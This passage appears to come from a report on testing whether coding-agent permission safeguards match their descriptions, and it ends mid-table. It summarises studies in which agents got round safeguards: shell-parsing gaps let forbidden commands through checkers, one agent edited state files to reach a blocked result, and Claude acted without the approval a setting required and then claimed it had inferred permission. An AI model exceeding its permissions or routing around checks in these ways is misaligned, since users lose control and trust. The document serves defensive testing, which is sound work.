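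Letting an agent run overnight or work on real data also has benefits, and a user might reasonably accept more damage to get more finished work. Anthropic reports that people on its business plans who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although they may have been more active to begin with. If the safeguard is described falsely, the user makes that choice with a wrong estimate of the damage.

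Practitioners say they adjust access to the protection they think they have. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, 81.3% when the scope of access was clearly bounded, and 55.1% when safeguards constrained risky actions. All three conditions depend on what the user believes about the environment, so a developer who wrongly thinks a sandbox hides credentials would still count it as isolated.

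Wider access can lead to damage even when no rule is broken. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. Another usually handled deletions himself and relied on backups and version control to undo mistakes. These precautions still work when a sandbox has a gap and the person has approved the wrong command.

Trust in a safeguard can also affect when people run an agent and for how long. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding that it had worked until 5 a.m. "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload," he said. He probably had almost no chance of stopping a dangerous action during those seven hours, and he had accepted this before the agent requested anything. This is a single favourable story that the vendor chose to publish, and nothing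 in it suggests that the safeguard failed.

Many users give up permission prompts even without a replacement safeguard. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some may be working inside a container where this is safe, while others may simply be tired of prompts. For users who are tired of prompts, a partly effective safeguard would be an improvement, as long as it didn't lead them to give the agent even more access.

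### Measured and inferred links

The argument that a false description leads to more damage has several links, and the evidence for them varies.

| Link | Best evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A description changes what users believe | Experiments with browsers and driver-assistance systems | Measured, but not for agent safeguards |
| People miss many dangerous commands at prompts | Anthropic's testers and Wauters's players | Measured in artificial settings |
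| People check less behind a protection they trust | Cymek and colleagues' circuit boards; three of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees | Measured for a robot, self-reported for agents |
| People grant more access when they feel protected | Salerno and colleagues' survey | Self-reported |
| People keep fewer backups when they trust a safeguard | None in these studies | Inferred |
| A false description increases total damage | The model, with assumed values | Inferred |

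The reply above depends most on the link between how protected developers feel and how much access they grant, which researchers could measure directly. They could give developers the same weak sandbox with either an accurate or an inflated description, ask them to prepare an agent for a realistic task, and record which credentials, folders and running times the developers choose. The agent wouldn't have to do anything dangerous, because the developers would make all of these choices before it started.

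## How to test a safeguard against its description

A developer can find out whether a stated protection is real by having an agent attempt the forbidden action somewhere it can do no harm. A *probe* is a small test of this kind, which shows whether one stated protection holds in one configuration. Suppose an invented agent tool, with modes much like Claude Code's, has one labelled "read-only". Testing that label takes seven steps:

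1. Collect the claims about the mode from the documentation, status bar, settings page and dialogs, and note the version of the software.
2. Turn each claim into a yes-or-no condition on something observable. "Read-only" might become "no file in the test folders has changed, appeared or disappeared".
3. List the modes, interfaces and access paths that the claim should cover.
4. Script the model's replies so that every run requests the same actions.
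5. Check the files themselves and not the log.
6. Plant a known fault to show that the test can fail.
7. Repeat the test for each new version.

The tester can use harmless text files as markers. In a disposable virtual machine without credentials, she puts one containing the word "original" in the project and another outside it. She records a *hash* of each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents change. The scripted model then sends the harness requests to overwrite the markers, create a new file beside them and delete a spare file.

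### What counts as a change

To write the condition, the tester has to decide what the label covers. For example, many people would expect a read-only mode to stop an MCP tool from sending a message, even though sending it changes no local file. Testing this requires a separate condition, such as "the test server received no message".

Some harmless commands also write to disk. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tests how coding agents check shell commands and proposes a stricter gate. When Li replayed commands from real agent sessions, this gate allowed 348 under a read-only policy, and five changed a file. All five were git commands that refreshed git's own index of the project. Li had declared an exception for such changes before the test and reported the result both ways, as five violations in 348 and as none. A tester who chose the exceptions after seeing the results could dismiss a real failure.

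### Making the agent try

An unchanged marker is evidence of protection only if the harness received a request to change it, and a live model may never make that request. In Li's trials with the model deepseek-v4.1-flash, 12 of 46 attempts had no forbidden effect. In nine of those 12, the model didn't call the shell, so the attempts didn't test the product's safeguards.

A *scripted provider* is a small program that takes the place of the model service and returns fixed replies, which the harness handles as it would a real model's. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* used one of about 170 lines to test the Crewroom harness. Scripted replies don't reproduce a real model's timing and typical behavior, so the tester should also do a few runs with a live model.

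If an action classifier enforces the mode, the tester should script the agent but keep the real classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems, ran Claude Code's auto mode with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, so its results don't measure the one Anthropic supplies.

Where the tester puts the instruction also affects the result. To test auto mode, *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction for each action in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. When the same instruction appeared in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This is reasonable, because auto mode treats a user's request as authorisation, but it means that a tester who types "overwrite the marker" into the chat has authorised the action she wants the classifier to block.

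### Checking the effect and the test

Log messages can be wrong about the behavior being tested, so a test that checks only the log can pass a safeguard that failed. In three of three runs, someone interrupted the Crewroom harness four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported the command as aborted, but the command ran to the end and had its effect. In another run, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but that command also finished.

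Effects can also appear after the harness exits. In 15 of 88 Crewroom runs, processes started by tools were still running one second after the exit, so the tester should compare the hashes again a few minutes later.

She also needs to know that her test can fail. The simplest control is to run the same script in a mode that permits edits, where the markers should change. If they don't, the script may contain a wrong path, and the earlier pass is not evidence that the safeguard works. She can then have a separate program overwrite a marker during a read-only run and check that the comparison reports the change. If the harness is open source, she can also remove the permission check from a throwaway copy. Crewroom's developer planted such faults in copies of his program. When he swapped the order of two parallel results, for example, 20 rows of the test suite failed, as they should.

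A test can also miss a fault because nobody runs it. Crewroom's engine can run directly or through a connection to another program, but for a time the default test run covered only the direct version. Every test in that run passed, and nobody noticed that tests of the connected version were failing.

The tests should also include ordinary work, since a mode that refuses everything would pass every test of whether it blocks forbidden actions. One change to Crewroom hid credential files from the agent and passed a security review, but a later check showed that an agent working in a subfolder could no longer read the project's own environment file.

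Finally, the tester should keep the old version of the software. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) names the release it was checked against, 2.1.322, and lists corrections to its earlier editions. Some were needed because Claude Code had changed, but at least one fixed a statement that had never been true. Rerunning a failed probe on the old release shows whether the software changed or the description was wrong from the start.

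### 72 combinations in 24 tests

A read-only mode may behave differently depending on how the session reached it, as Claude Code's plan mode does when the user has made bypassPermissions available. The tester could therefore vary the session's starting mode, the interface and the access path. Six modes, four interfaces and three access paths give 72 combinations.

*Pairwise testing* reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every two values appear together in at least one test. A starting mode and an interface can be paired in 24 ways, and each test covers one pair, so she needs at least 24 tests. The table shows that 24 are enough. Each cell is one test and gives the access path to use.

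| Starting mode | Terminal | Code editor | Desktop app | Unattended script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | File tool | Shell | MCP tool | File tool |
| Accept edits | Shell | MCP tool | File tool | Shell |
| Read-only | MCP tool | File tool | Shell | MCP tool |
| Auto | File tool | Shell | MCP tool | File tool |
| Don't ask | Shell | MCP tool | File tool | Shell |
| Bypass | MCP tool | File tool | Shell | MCP tool |

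Every row and every column contains all three access paths, so each mode and each interface meets each path.

This shortcut works because most faults are simple. In studies from 1999 to 2004, NIST, the US standards institute, found that one or two parameters caused most software failures and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more, according to its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. In one NASA database application, 67% of the failures needed only one parameter value to trigger them, and 93% needed at most two.

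Pairwise testing can miss faults that need three conditions at once. Suppose read-only mode fails only when the session started in Bypass, the user is in the desktop app and the agent uses an MCP tool. The table's test for Bypass and the desktop app uses the shell instead of an MCP tool, so all 24 tests pass. The tests have only a one-in-three chance of including any particular combination of starting mode, app and tool.

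If each scripted test takes a minute, the tester should run all 72. Pairwise testing is more useful when there are more things to vary. Adding three operating systems, a sandbox that is on or off, and two software versions produces 864 combinations, but 24 well-chosen tests can still cover every pair of settings.

Neither set covers anything the tester forgot to list. For example, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a session in auto mode overrides the permission mode set for a *subagent*, a second agent that the first one starts. A tester who never starts a subagent won't discover this. The tests also run events in a fixed order, whereas the model checking that Rushby applied to autopilot modes searches every order.

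### How much one developer could confirm

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* applies this kind of testing to a whole program. Its author, Resham Joshi, divided harness design into 30 decisions and described what each should guarantee using *invariants*, conditions that must always hold. For example, the harness must never answer an approval request automatically. The decisions produced 83 separate clauses, and Joshi labelled each by the evidence for it in his own harness, Crewroom.

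| Label | Meaning | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | A test or live check passed, with no counterexample in the cases tried | 56 |
| Believed | Joshi reasoned it out, saw it once or tested only parts of it | 12 |
| Open | Unresolved, or false in Crewroom and not yet fixed | 15 |

About two thirds of the clauses therefore had a passing test. The open clauses include basic protections. For example, deny rules should apply before the permission mode or any other approval, but in Crewroom they didn't always.

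Joshi then scored Crewroom on a 30-item checklist based on the same decisions. Eleven items held, 14 did not and five went untested. One counterexample was enough to fail an item, and one observation could fail several, so the 14 failures came from 12 distinct observations. Most scenarios ran once, in an unattended mode, and nobody else checked the scoring. The result is a poor measure of Crewroom's overall quality, but it is good evidence that a developer who knows a harness well can still be wrong about it. It also suggests that vendors could mark each safeguard in their documentation as tested, believed or open.

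### Comparing a checker with the shell

In the table of 24 tests, "shell" stands for every command an agent could write, so the refusal of one command is little evidence that another would be refused. Li tested shell commands in far more depth for eight coding agents: Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex.

Each of these products reads a command's text, decides whether to allow it and then passes the same text to a shell, which interprets it again. The two interpretations can differ. ParseGap gives a command to the vendor's unmodified checker and separately runs it in an isolated container with no network. It records which programs start and which files change, both in the workspace and in watched folders outside it. ParseGap counts a violation if the checker allows a command whose recorded effects break the policy.

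Li ran every candidate command first and kept only those that had a forbidden effect, which left 4,174 cases. Without this step, the test could penalize a checker for allowing a malformed, harmless command or credit it for refusing one.

The violations came from 17 root causes, of which 15 were defects and two were permissive defaults. Li describes three places where authorisation and execution can separate:

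- The checker and the shell divide the text into commands differently. Seven of the root causes were of this kind.
- Both agree on which program will run, but that program's own options let it write files or start other programs. Every checker allowed some of these cases, from 9 to 47 of 55.
- The decision to allow a command also changes the sandbox. Codex's read-only sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases by itself. When Li added allow rules for inspection commands, 39 of the 55 ran without the sandbox.

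The Codex result shows why testers need to test settings in combination. The sandbox would have passed a test on its own, and a developer who added the allow rules would have had no reason to expect them to weaken it.

Li also connected the eight products to two live models. Forbidden effects occurred in all 16 pairings, and in 14 of them the product was running under rules meant to restrict it. All 56 control trials produced the expected results, so the safeguards were switched on. The prompts asked for the test actions directly, so these trials show that the effects are possible but not how often they occur in ordinary work.

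A stricter checker also stops more harmless commands. Codex's rules stopped 37 of 161 read-only commands (23%) and let through 2 of 316 commands that were not read-only. Under the same policy, the checkers that stopped fewer than 4% of the read-only commands let through between 12 and 53 of the 316.

Li's own gate interprets each command once and runs exactly that interpretation. It allowed none of the 4,174 cases and stopped 12 of the 161 harmless commands. Audits found eight security faults in one early version and six in the next, so the gate needed repeated testing too. Li told the vendors about the defects in their software on 22 November 2026, so later versions may behave differently.

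### Reviewing and proving the code

Reading a permission module's code can suggest probes that nobody would think of from the outside. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) had a language model follow a structured procedure to review five permission and governance modules from agent projects. The review reported 49 defects, which Kwon sorted into four classes, although the published class counts add up to only 41.

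| Class of defect | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Semantic boundary | Valid code with the wrong meaning, such as an approval for one session labelled as permanent |
| Silent failure | An error that looks like a normal answer, such as a crash reported as "deny" |
| Missing guard | An assumption that nothing enforces, such as a timeout that must be above zero |
| Dead code | A check that can never run |

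A tester can design a test from such a finding. To check the approval labelled as permanent, she would give it to a harmless command in one session, then run the same command in a new session and see whether the prompt returns.

The procedure may add little. A human reviewer had independently noted eight problems in the modules. In the first comparison, the structured review fully identified two of them and a plain request to find defects identified none. When Kwon repeated the comparison in separate sessions, the structured review scored 6 of 24 and the plain request scored 5 of 24. In a later test of 184 runs, the structured prompt did no better than a one-sentence prompt, and the choice of model mattered more. A team would probably gain more from a stronger model than from a longer procedure.

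Mathematical proof can cover cases that no tester tried, but only if it applies to the code that runs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems for agents. Eleven express the user's policy in a formal language, which gives each rule an exact meaning. None verifies that its software enforces the policy. Two include formal analyses of their designs but not of their implementations. Michael and Roesner argue that verification is practical because the code that enforces permissions is a small part of an agent.

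A verified component still needs testing, because the harness may route some actions around it. Programs such as Shi and colleagues' checker, which compares tools' descriptions with their code, can help testers choose which tools to test first.

### Safeguards that work at a rate

A file permission that blocks a write once will normally block the same write again in the same configuration. An action classifier may block one deletion and allow a slightly different one, so the tester has to estimate how often the classifier is wrong.

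A classifier's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions it allows. Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a false-negative rate of 17% for auto mode's classifier. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would block about eight of them and miss two, but it would also block about 40 harmless actions. About five in six of its blocks would be false alarms, despite the low false-positive rate.

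Developers can usually lower a safeguard's false positive rate or its false negative rate only by raising the other. Anthropic's classifier first makes a quick decision, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions (false positives) and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones (false negatives). Adding the slower stage reduced false positives to 0.4% but raised false negatives to 17%.

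A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

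p ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound from 3/n |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In Li's benchmark, none of 90 attacks against his gate succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 3.3% on the attack success rate. Li reports 4.1% because he uses a slightly more cautious two-sided interval.

The formula requires independent trials drawn at random from the situations that matter. It doesn't apply to the 24 pairwise tests, because the tester chose them deliberately. Repeating one marker test 300 times against a fixed rule doesn't help either, because every repetition would give the same result.

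Repeated runs also make one of Anthropic's strongest results harder to interpret. Anthropic's August announcement describes an evaluation by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeated runs of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4%. The right figure is probably between the two.

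Even that bound covers only attacks like those in the test. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time, according to Willison's weblog (2026).

### Why one test found 17% and another 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent stress test of auto mode, reported a false-negative rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4%). Because the two tests used very different tasks, the paper doesn't present this result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%.

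Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The true rate for actions like these 52 could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

Ji and colleagues instead wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Machine Heart's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, lists four kinds of task: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how much an action could affect and whether the environment was high-risk. The agent made 253 changes, and the researchers judged whether the user had authorised each one.

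Many of those changes never reached the classifier. Anthropic lets auto mode edit files inside the project without review, on the grounds that users can inspect and undo such edits through version control. These edits made up 36.8% of the changes in the stress test. The published counts and percentages imply this breakdown:

| What auto mode did | Unauthorised changes | Authorised changes |
|---|---|---|
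| Reviewed and blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Reviewed and allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Allowed without review | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised changes (81.0%). The classifier reviewed 91 of the changes and missed 64 of those (70.3%). The other 51, or 36% of the 142, never reached the classifier, so even a perfect one would not have blocked them.

The missing reviews mattered most when the agent had to remove old build files, where the false-negative rate was 92.9%. The command-line tool it expected was unavailable, so the agent instead edited the files that recorded the system's state. An agent might make fewer such edits in a real project with working tools. But the test shows that an agent can sometimes reach the same result by a route the safeguard doesn't cover. A marker test with several access paths might also reveal this.

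The 70.3% miss rate on reviewed changes has a different cause, which Anthropic's analysis helps explain. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Ji and colleagues built their whole test from ambiguous requests that invite this mistake. That ambiguity probably also explains why the classifier blocked 31.9% of the authorised changes it reviewed, compared with 0.4% of ordinary actions at Anthropic.

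For routine work with specific instructions, Anthropic's figures are the better guide. Someone who gives an agent vague requests on shared systems can expect worse results, though the 81% figure is specific to this benchmark. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since April. After the safety company Apollo Research shared successful attacks, the miss rate on Apollo's test attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These were deliberate attacks rather than ambiguous requests, so the improvement may not carry over to the stress test's tasks.

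### Fixed limits or a classifier

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Willison wrote that he still wanted agents to run in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections "in a deterministic way". He trusted such limits far more than a model's judgement. By August, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step. But it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he wanted more independent evidence that it could resist planted instructions. He was particularly worried about malicious software that looks like a normal part of running a project's tests. He preferred to keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach.

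Anthropic answers that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance. Users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Even an imperfect classifier can greatly reduce risk compared with turning off permission checks completely. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the risks from planted instructions and data leaks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", and that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

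Willison has the stronger case where one failure would be unacceptable. A tester can check whether a sandboxed process can read a particular credentials file and get a definite answer for that configuration. No practical number of passed tests could give the same certainty about a classifier, and an attacker can keep looking for an input it allows. Anthropic's argument is better for actions that are harmful only in context. A sandbox that lets an agent edit a project can't block only the deletions the user didn't want.

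Many developers could set fixed limits around credentials and production systems and use a classifier for the work inside those limits. The Codex result in ParseGap is a reason to test the fixed limits too.

### Testing the person

Once the probes have established what a setting does, a researcher can find out whether users know it. She shows people the setting as the product presents it and asks them to predict what it will block. The marker tests supply the correct answers. For the invented read-only mode, the results might look like this:

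| Attempt by the agent | Users who expect a block | What the probe found |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file with the file tool | 95% | Blocked |
| Write to a folder outside the project through the shell | 30% | Blocked |
| Change a file with an MCP tool | 85% | Not blocked |
| Read a credentials file | 40% | Not blocked |

These people overestimate the protection against MCP tools and underestimate it for the folder outside the project. An average score would hide this. The questions should include actions that the setting allows, or a person who answers "blocked" every time would get a perfect score. For a classifier, the researcher could ask people how many of 100 dangerous commands it would stop, then compare their answers with its measured rate on the same kind of command.

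Wu, Gupta and colleagues used this method to study private browsing. Even a small study can detect large misunderstandings. A result near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points with 35 people and about 10 with 100.

In mid-2026, Claude's chat application offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". In walkthroughs by Michael and Roesner, Claude sometimes acted without asking even when "Needs approval" was selected. In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's record of the request showed that approval was not required. When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. The only way they found to stop this behaviour was to remove access to the tool.

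A researcher could show people that setting and ask whether Claude will always wait for approval before creating a draft. Half would see the existing label, and half would see a label that explains the exception. If many in the first group expect Claude to wait and few in the second do, the existing label is causing the mistake. If both groups expect it to wait, the explanation is accurate but doesn't correct the mistake.

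## Correcting the display, the documentation and the product

A company that finds such a mismatch can make the software wait for approval every time, reword the label so that it describes a weaker safeguard, or show users which actions currently run without approval.

Enforcing the claim is best when the harm is hard to undo and software can check the whole condition. CrewAI's promise not to repeat completed work is a good candidate because a payment made twice may be difficult to recover. Enforcement also has drawbacks. An external gate like Khan's blocks legitimate work when it goes down, and safer defaults in MCP hosts lead to more prompts.

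Narrowing the claim makes sense when the design is sound but the documentation describes it too broadly, as with LangGraph's pause. It is also the only honest option for an action classifier that stops nine in ten dangerous actions, because no software change will make it stop all of them.

Showing the real state suits protections that depend on a user's settings, where no fixed sentence could be true for everyone.

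A company can also make these corrections in sequence. It can correct a web page on the day it confirms a problem, whereas a software fix may take weeks and reaches only the people who install it. The company can therefore narrow the claim first, then restore the stronger wording once the fix is out and state which version it applies from.

### A display of the permissions in force

Most of the time, an agent's user sees only the name of the permission mode. Someone who once saved a rule for Python commands and forgot about it would learn more from a list of what will happen to particular actions. For an invented tool in Manual mode with its sandbox off, the list might look like this:

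| Action or rule | What happens now | Enforced by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a Python command | Runs without asking | Nothing | "Don't ask again", saved 3 June |
| Delete a file with `rm` | Asks the user | Harness | Manual mode |
| Open `~/.aws/credentials` with the file tool | Blocked | Harness | Deny rule in personal settings |
| Open the same file from a Python script | Runs without asking | Nothing | Saved Python rule, sandbox off |
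| "Ask before deleting logs" | The model reads it as advice | Nothing | `CLAUDE.md` |

The *effective permissions* are those that result when the harness merges the mode, the saved rules and the settings from the user, the project and any administrator. Without a list of them, users have to work them out themselves.

The harness should fill in each row by running a sample action through the same code that decides real tool calls. If a developer writes separate code for the display, an update can change the enforcement code but not the display code, making the display another false description. No list can cover every command, so users should also be able to type in a command and see the decision without running it.

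The status bar has room for much less. Under Degani and Heymann's test for cockpit displays, a display may merge two states if the difference between them doesn't matter to the task. The difference between Manual mode with the Python rule and Manual mode without it does matter, so they need different labels. For Manual mode with the rule, "Manual, Python runs without asking" would be enough.

The research prototype *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) already marks rules as enforced or advisory. A developer adds rules to a coding agent in plain language. Hedwig turns "never write to files under config/prod/" into a hard constraint, which its program enforces, and treats a request to reuse existing helper functions as guidance for the model. It shows the developer this interpretation before saving the rule. Developers who write rules in `CLAUDE.md` don't get this feedback.

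The sorting can go wrong. In Yan's study of written rules, people rejected most of the matching controls that a language model reported. A harness should therefore mark a rule as enforced only after it has built the control and used it to block a sample action.

### Changes the user did not make

Users can easily miss that a permission prompt no longer appears, just as pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator overlooked indications that had vanished. When a protection weakens, the harness should therefore display a notice that names the cause and stays on screen until the user dismisses it.

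Agents that adjust their own autonomy make this harder because they can change in many small steps. Hedwig scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the developer has refused similar ones. It silently approves actions scoring above 0.90, approves those between 0.20 and 0.90 but lists them for later inspection, and stops to ask about those below 0.20. Each decision by the developer adjusts the scoring, so an edit that needed approval on Monday may go through silently on Friday, a change Leveson would call an indirect mode transition.

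Hedwig's users can run one command to display the thresholds and another to withdraw trust from a single topic, such as changes to a public interface. But they won't think to check the thresholds unless they already suspect that the thresholds have changed.

Learning from approvals also assumes that users consider what they approve. In the evaluation, a history with at least 90% approvals made Hedwig ask for permission less often. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so a user with that average rate would qualify for less oversight, perhaps without having read the prompts.

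Shukla and colleagues have not tested Hedwig with users. They compared it with Claude Code on two small programming tasks containing 11 file changes, using synthetic records of a cautious and a permissive developer. For the cautious developer, a separate model judged that four changes needed approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, with the same preferences written in `CLAUDE.md`, asked about two. For the permissive developer, no change needed approval, but Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did.

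Each condition ran once. Hedwig had learned from 20 invented decisions repeated three times, and the count leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the products, but it includes another case of a model failing to follow a written rule.

### A record of what the safeguards did

At the end of a session, Hedwig reports how many interruptions came from its policy and how many from the model's uncertainty. In one demonstration, three came from the policy and one from the model's uncertainty. A developer who finds the agent annoying can then see whether changing a setting would help.

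To judge a safeguard, users would learn more from a record of blocked actions than from hundreds of uneventful sessions. Each entry should name the action and the rule or sandbox limit that blocked it. It should also list any later action that reached the same target, since an agent may get around a refusal, as Bell Main's agent did when it made the forbidden edits through Python. The harness has to keep the record where the agent can't edit it.

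A record requires no attention until someone opens it. Shukla and colleagues also surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred to be consulted at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. A reasonable design for these people would keep the full list and the record one click away, and interrupt them only for a serious action or a weakened protection.

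### Approvals that describe consequences

An approval prompt can describe the next action accurately and still leave out why it is dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has allowed both the tool and the recipient.

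The researchers designed an approval screen that quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact file and recipient, and briefly states the combined effect, which is that the auditor would receive an attachment containing material from the raw rows. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. The user, not the software, decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

The test used 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

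| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Description and exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Inputs, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

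Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, so the difference between their results measures the effect of organising those facts. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the new screen, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The new screen didn't help with violations that depended on a link across several steps, and participants approved 7 of 30 of these with each interface.

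The new screen took about twice as long to read as the short description. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and the difference in how often people approve unsafe requests stays the same, the new screen would add roughly 4.7 hours of reading per 1,000 requests and prevent about 0.3 unsafe approvals, or one for every 15 hours of added reading. People who see so few unsafe requests would probably also become less attentive than these volunteers, for whom half the requests were unsafe. The extra reading may be worthwhile before an agent sends company data to an outsider, but not before every shell command.

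The consequence statement is itself a stated protection, and it can be wrong. In a separate test, the monitor that produces the statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. For violations that built up over several steps, detection fell from 86.2% to 63.8% when the record of the agent's actions was incomplete. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a false one.

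Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor to block actions automatically. Unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. When software can check a restriction, enforcing it seems to protect users better than asking them to read about it.

### Rewriting "the agent cannot access your secrets"

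The claim that an agent "cannot access secrets" is ambiguous. "Secrets" could mean a credentials file, a key in an environment variable or a password pasted into the chat. "Access" could mean reading a key or using it, and an MCP server with its own cloud key lets the agent change an account without reading the key. "Cannot" could mean that the operating system or the harness blocks access, or only that the model has been instructed not to try.

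For version 4.2 of an invented tool, a testable statement might be:

> In version 4.2, with the sandbox on, the agent's file tools and sandboxed shell commands cannot read `~/.aws/credentials`. The harness blocks the file tools, and the operating system blocks the commands. If the sandbox cannot start, shell commands do not run. This protection does not cover MCP servers, hooks, commands outside the sandbox, or copies of the keys stored elsewhere, including in saved commands.

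A tester can replace the credentials with a harmless marker file and check each part.

| Part of the statement | Test |
|---|---|
| Scope | Request the marker through each file tool and from a shell script |
| Layer | Turn off the harness's check in a test copy and see whether the sandbox still stops the script |
| Failure | Prevent the sandbox from starting and request a shell command |
| Exceptions | Request the marker through an MCP tool, which should succeed |
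| Version | Repeat the tests on the next release |

If the MCP tool can't read the marker, the statement understates the protection and also needs correcting.

The exception for saved commands exists because those commands can contain secrets. *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, where Claude Code had saved them as part of approved commands. A developer who approves a command containing a password can therefore publish the password with the project, even if the agent never opens a credentials file.

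The full statement is too long for a settings page, so it belongs in the documentation. In the study of private browsing, Firefox's shorter explanation dropped an important warning, and many more readers made mistakes. A short label should therefore keep the exception most likely to cause harm, such as "Blocks file tools and sandboxed commands. MCP servers can still read this file."

Some vendors already state such limits in their documentation. In its reference for the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, Anthropic lists which versions accept a particular field in a tool's annotations and says of the annotations that clients "shouldn’t rely on the hints for security decisions."

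Exceptions to approval prompts matter just as much. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Coding-Agenten*, an article on the German site KIberblick, that Claude Code asks before using MCP servers included in a project only in interactive sessions. Unattended runs and sessions started through the SDK load those servers without asking, because nobody is there to answer. Anthropic documents this, but a developer who knows only the interactive prompt might not expect it when moving the same project to an automated build.

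### From a private report to a public notice

Someone who finds that a safeguard doesn't work usually reports it to the developer privately. If the developer accepts it as a defect, the next steps are to fix it and publish an *advisory*, a public notice of the affected versions and the remedy. Many advisories have a CVE identifier, which refers to an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Security scanners compare installed software with that catalogue and warn about matches.

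The developer may dispute that there is a defect. Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, describes how the firm Pillar Security reported the flaw to OpenCode's developer in late August 2026. About a month later, the developer confirmed receipt but replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", meaning the set of attacks it tries to resist. Pillar Security, which published its own account on 19 October, says the developer nevertheless fixed the problem on 28 September without a CVE or an advisory.

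A company may reasonably limit what it defends against, but users need to know the limit when they decide whether to connect a server. The silent fix also left users worse informed than an open dispute would have, because scanners had no entry to match and a business running an old version received no warning.

Five advisories published between 13 and 16 October 2026 show how differently the process can end. All concerned agent products in which something could run without the check a user would expect. Cornelißen lists the affected versions and remedies:

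| Product | Affected versions | Fix | What a user could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | Before 2.25.4 | 2.25.4, released 12 September | Update |
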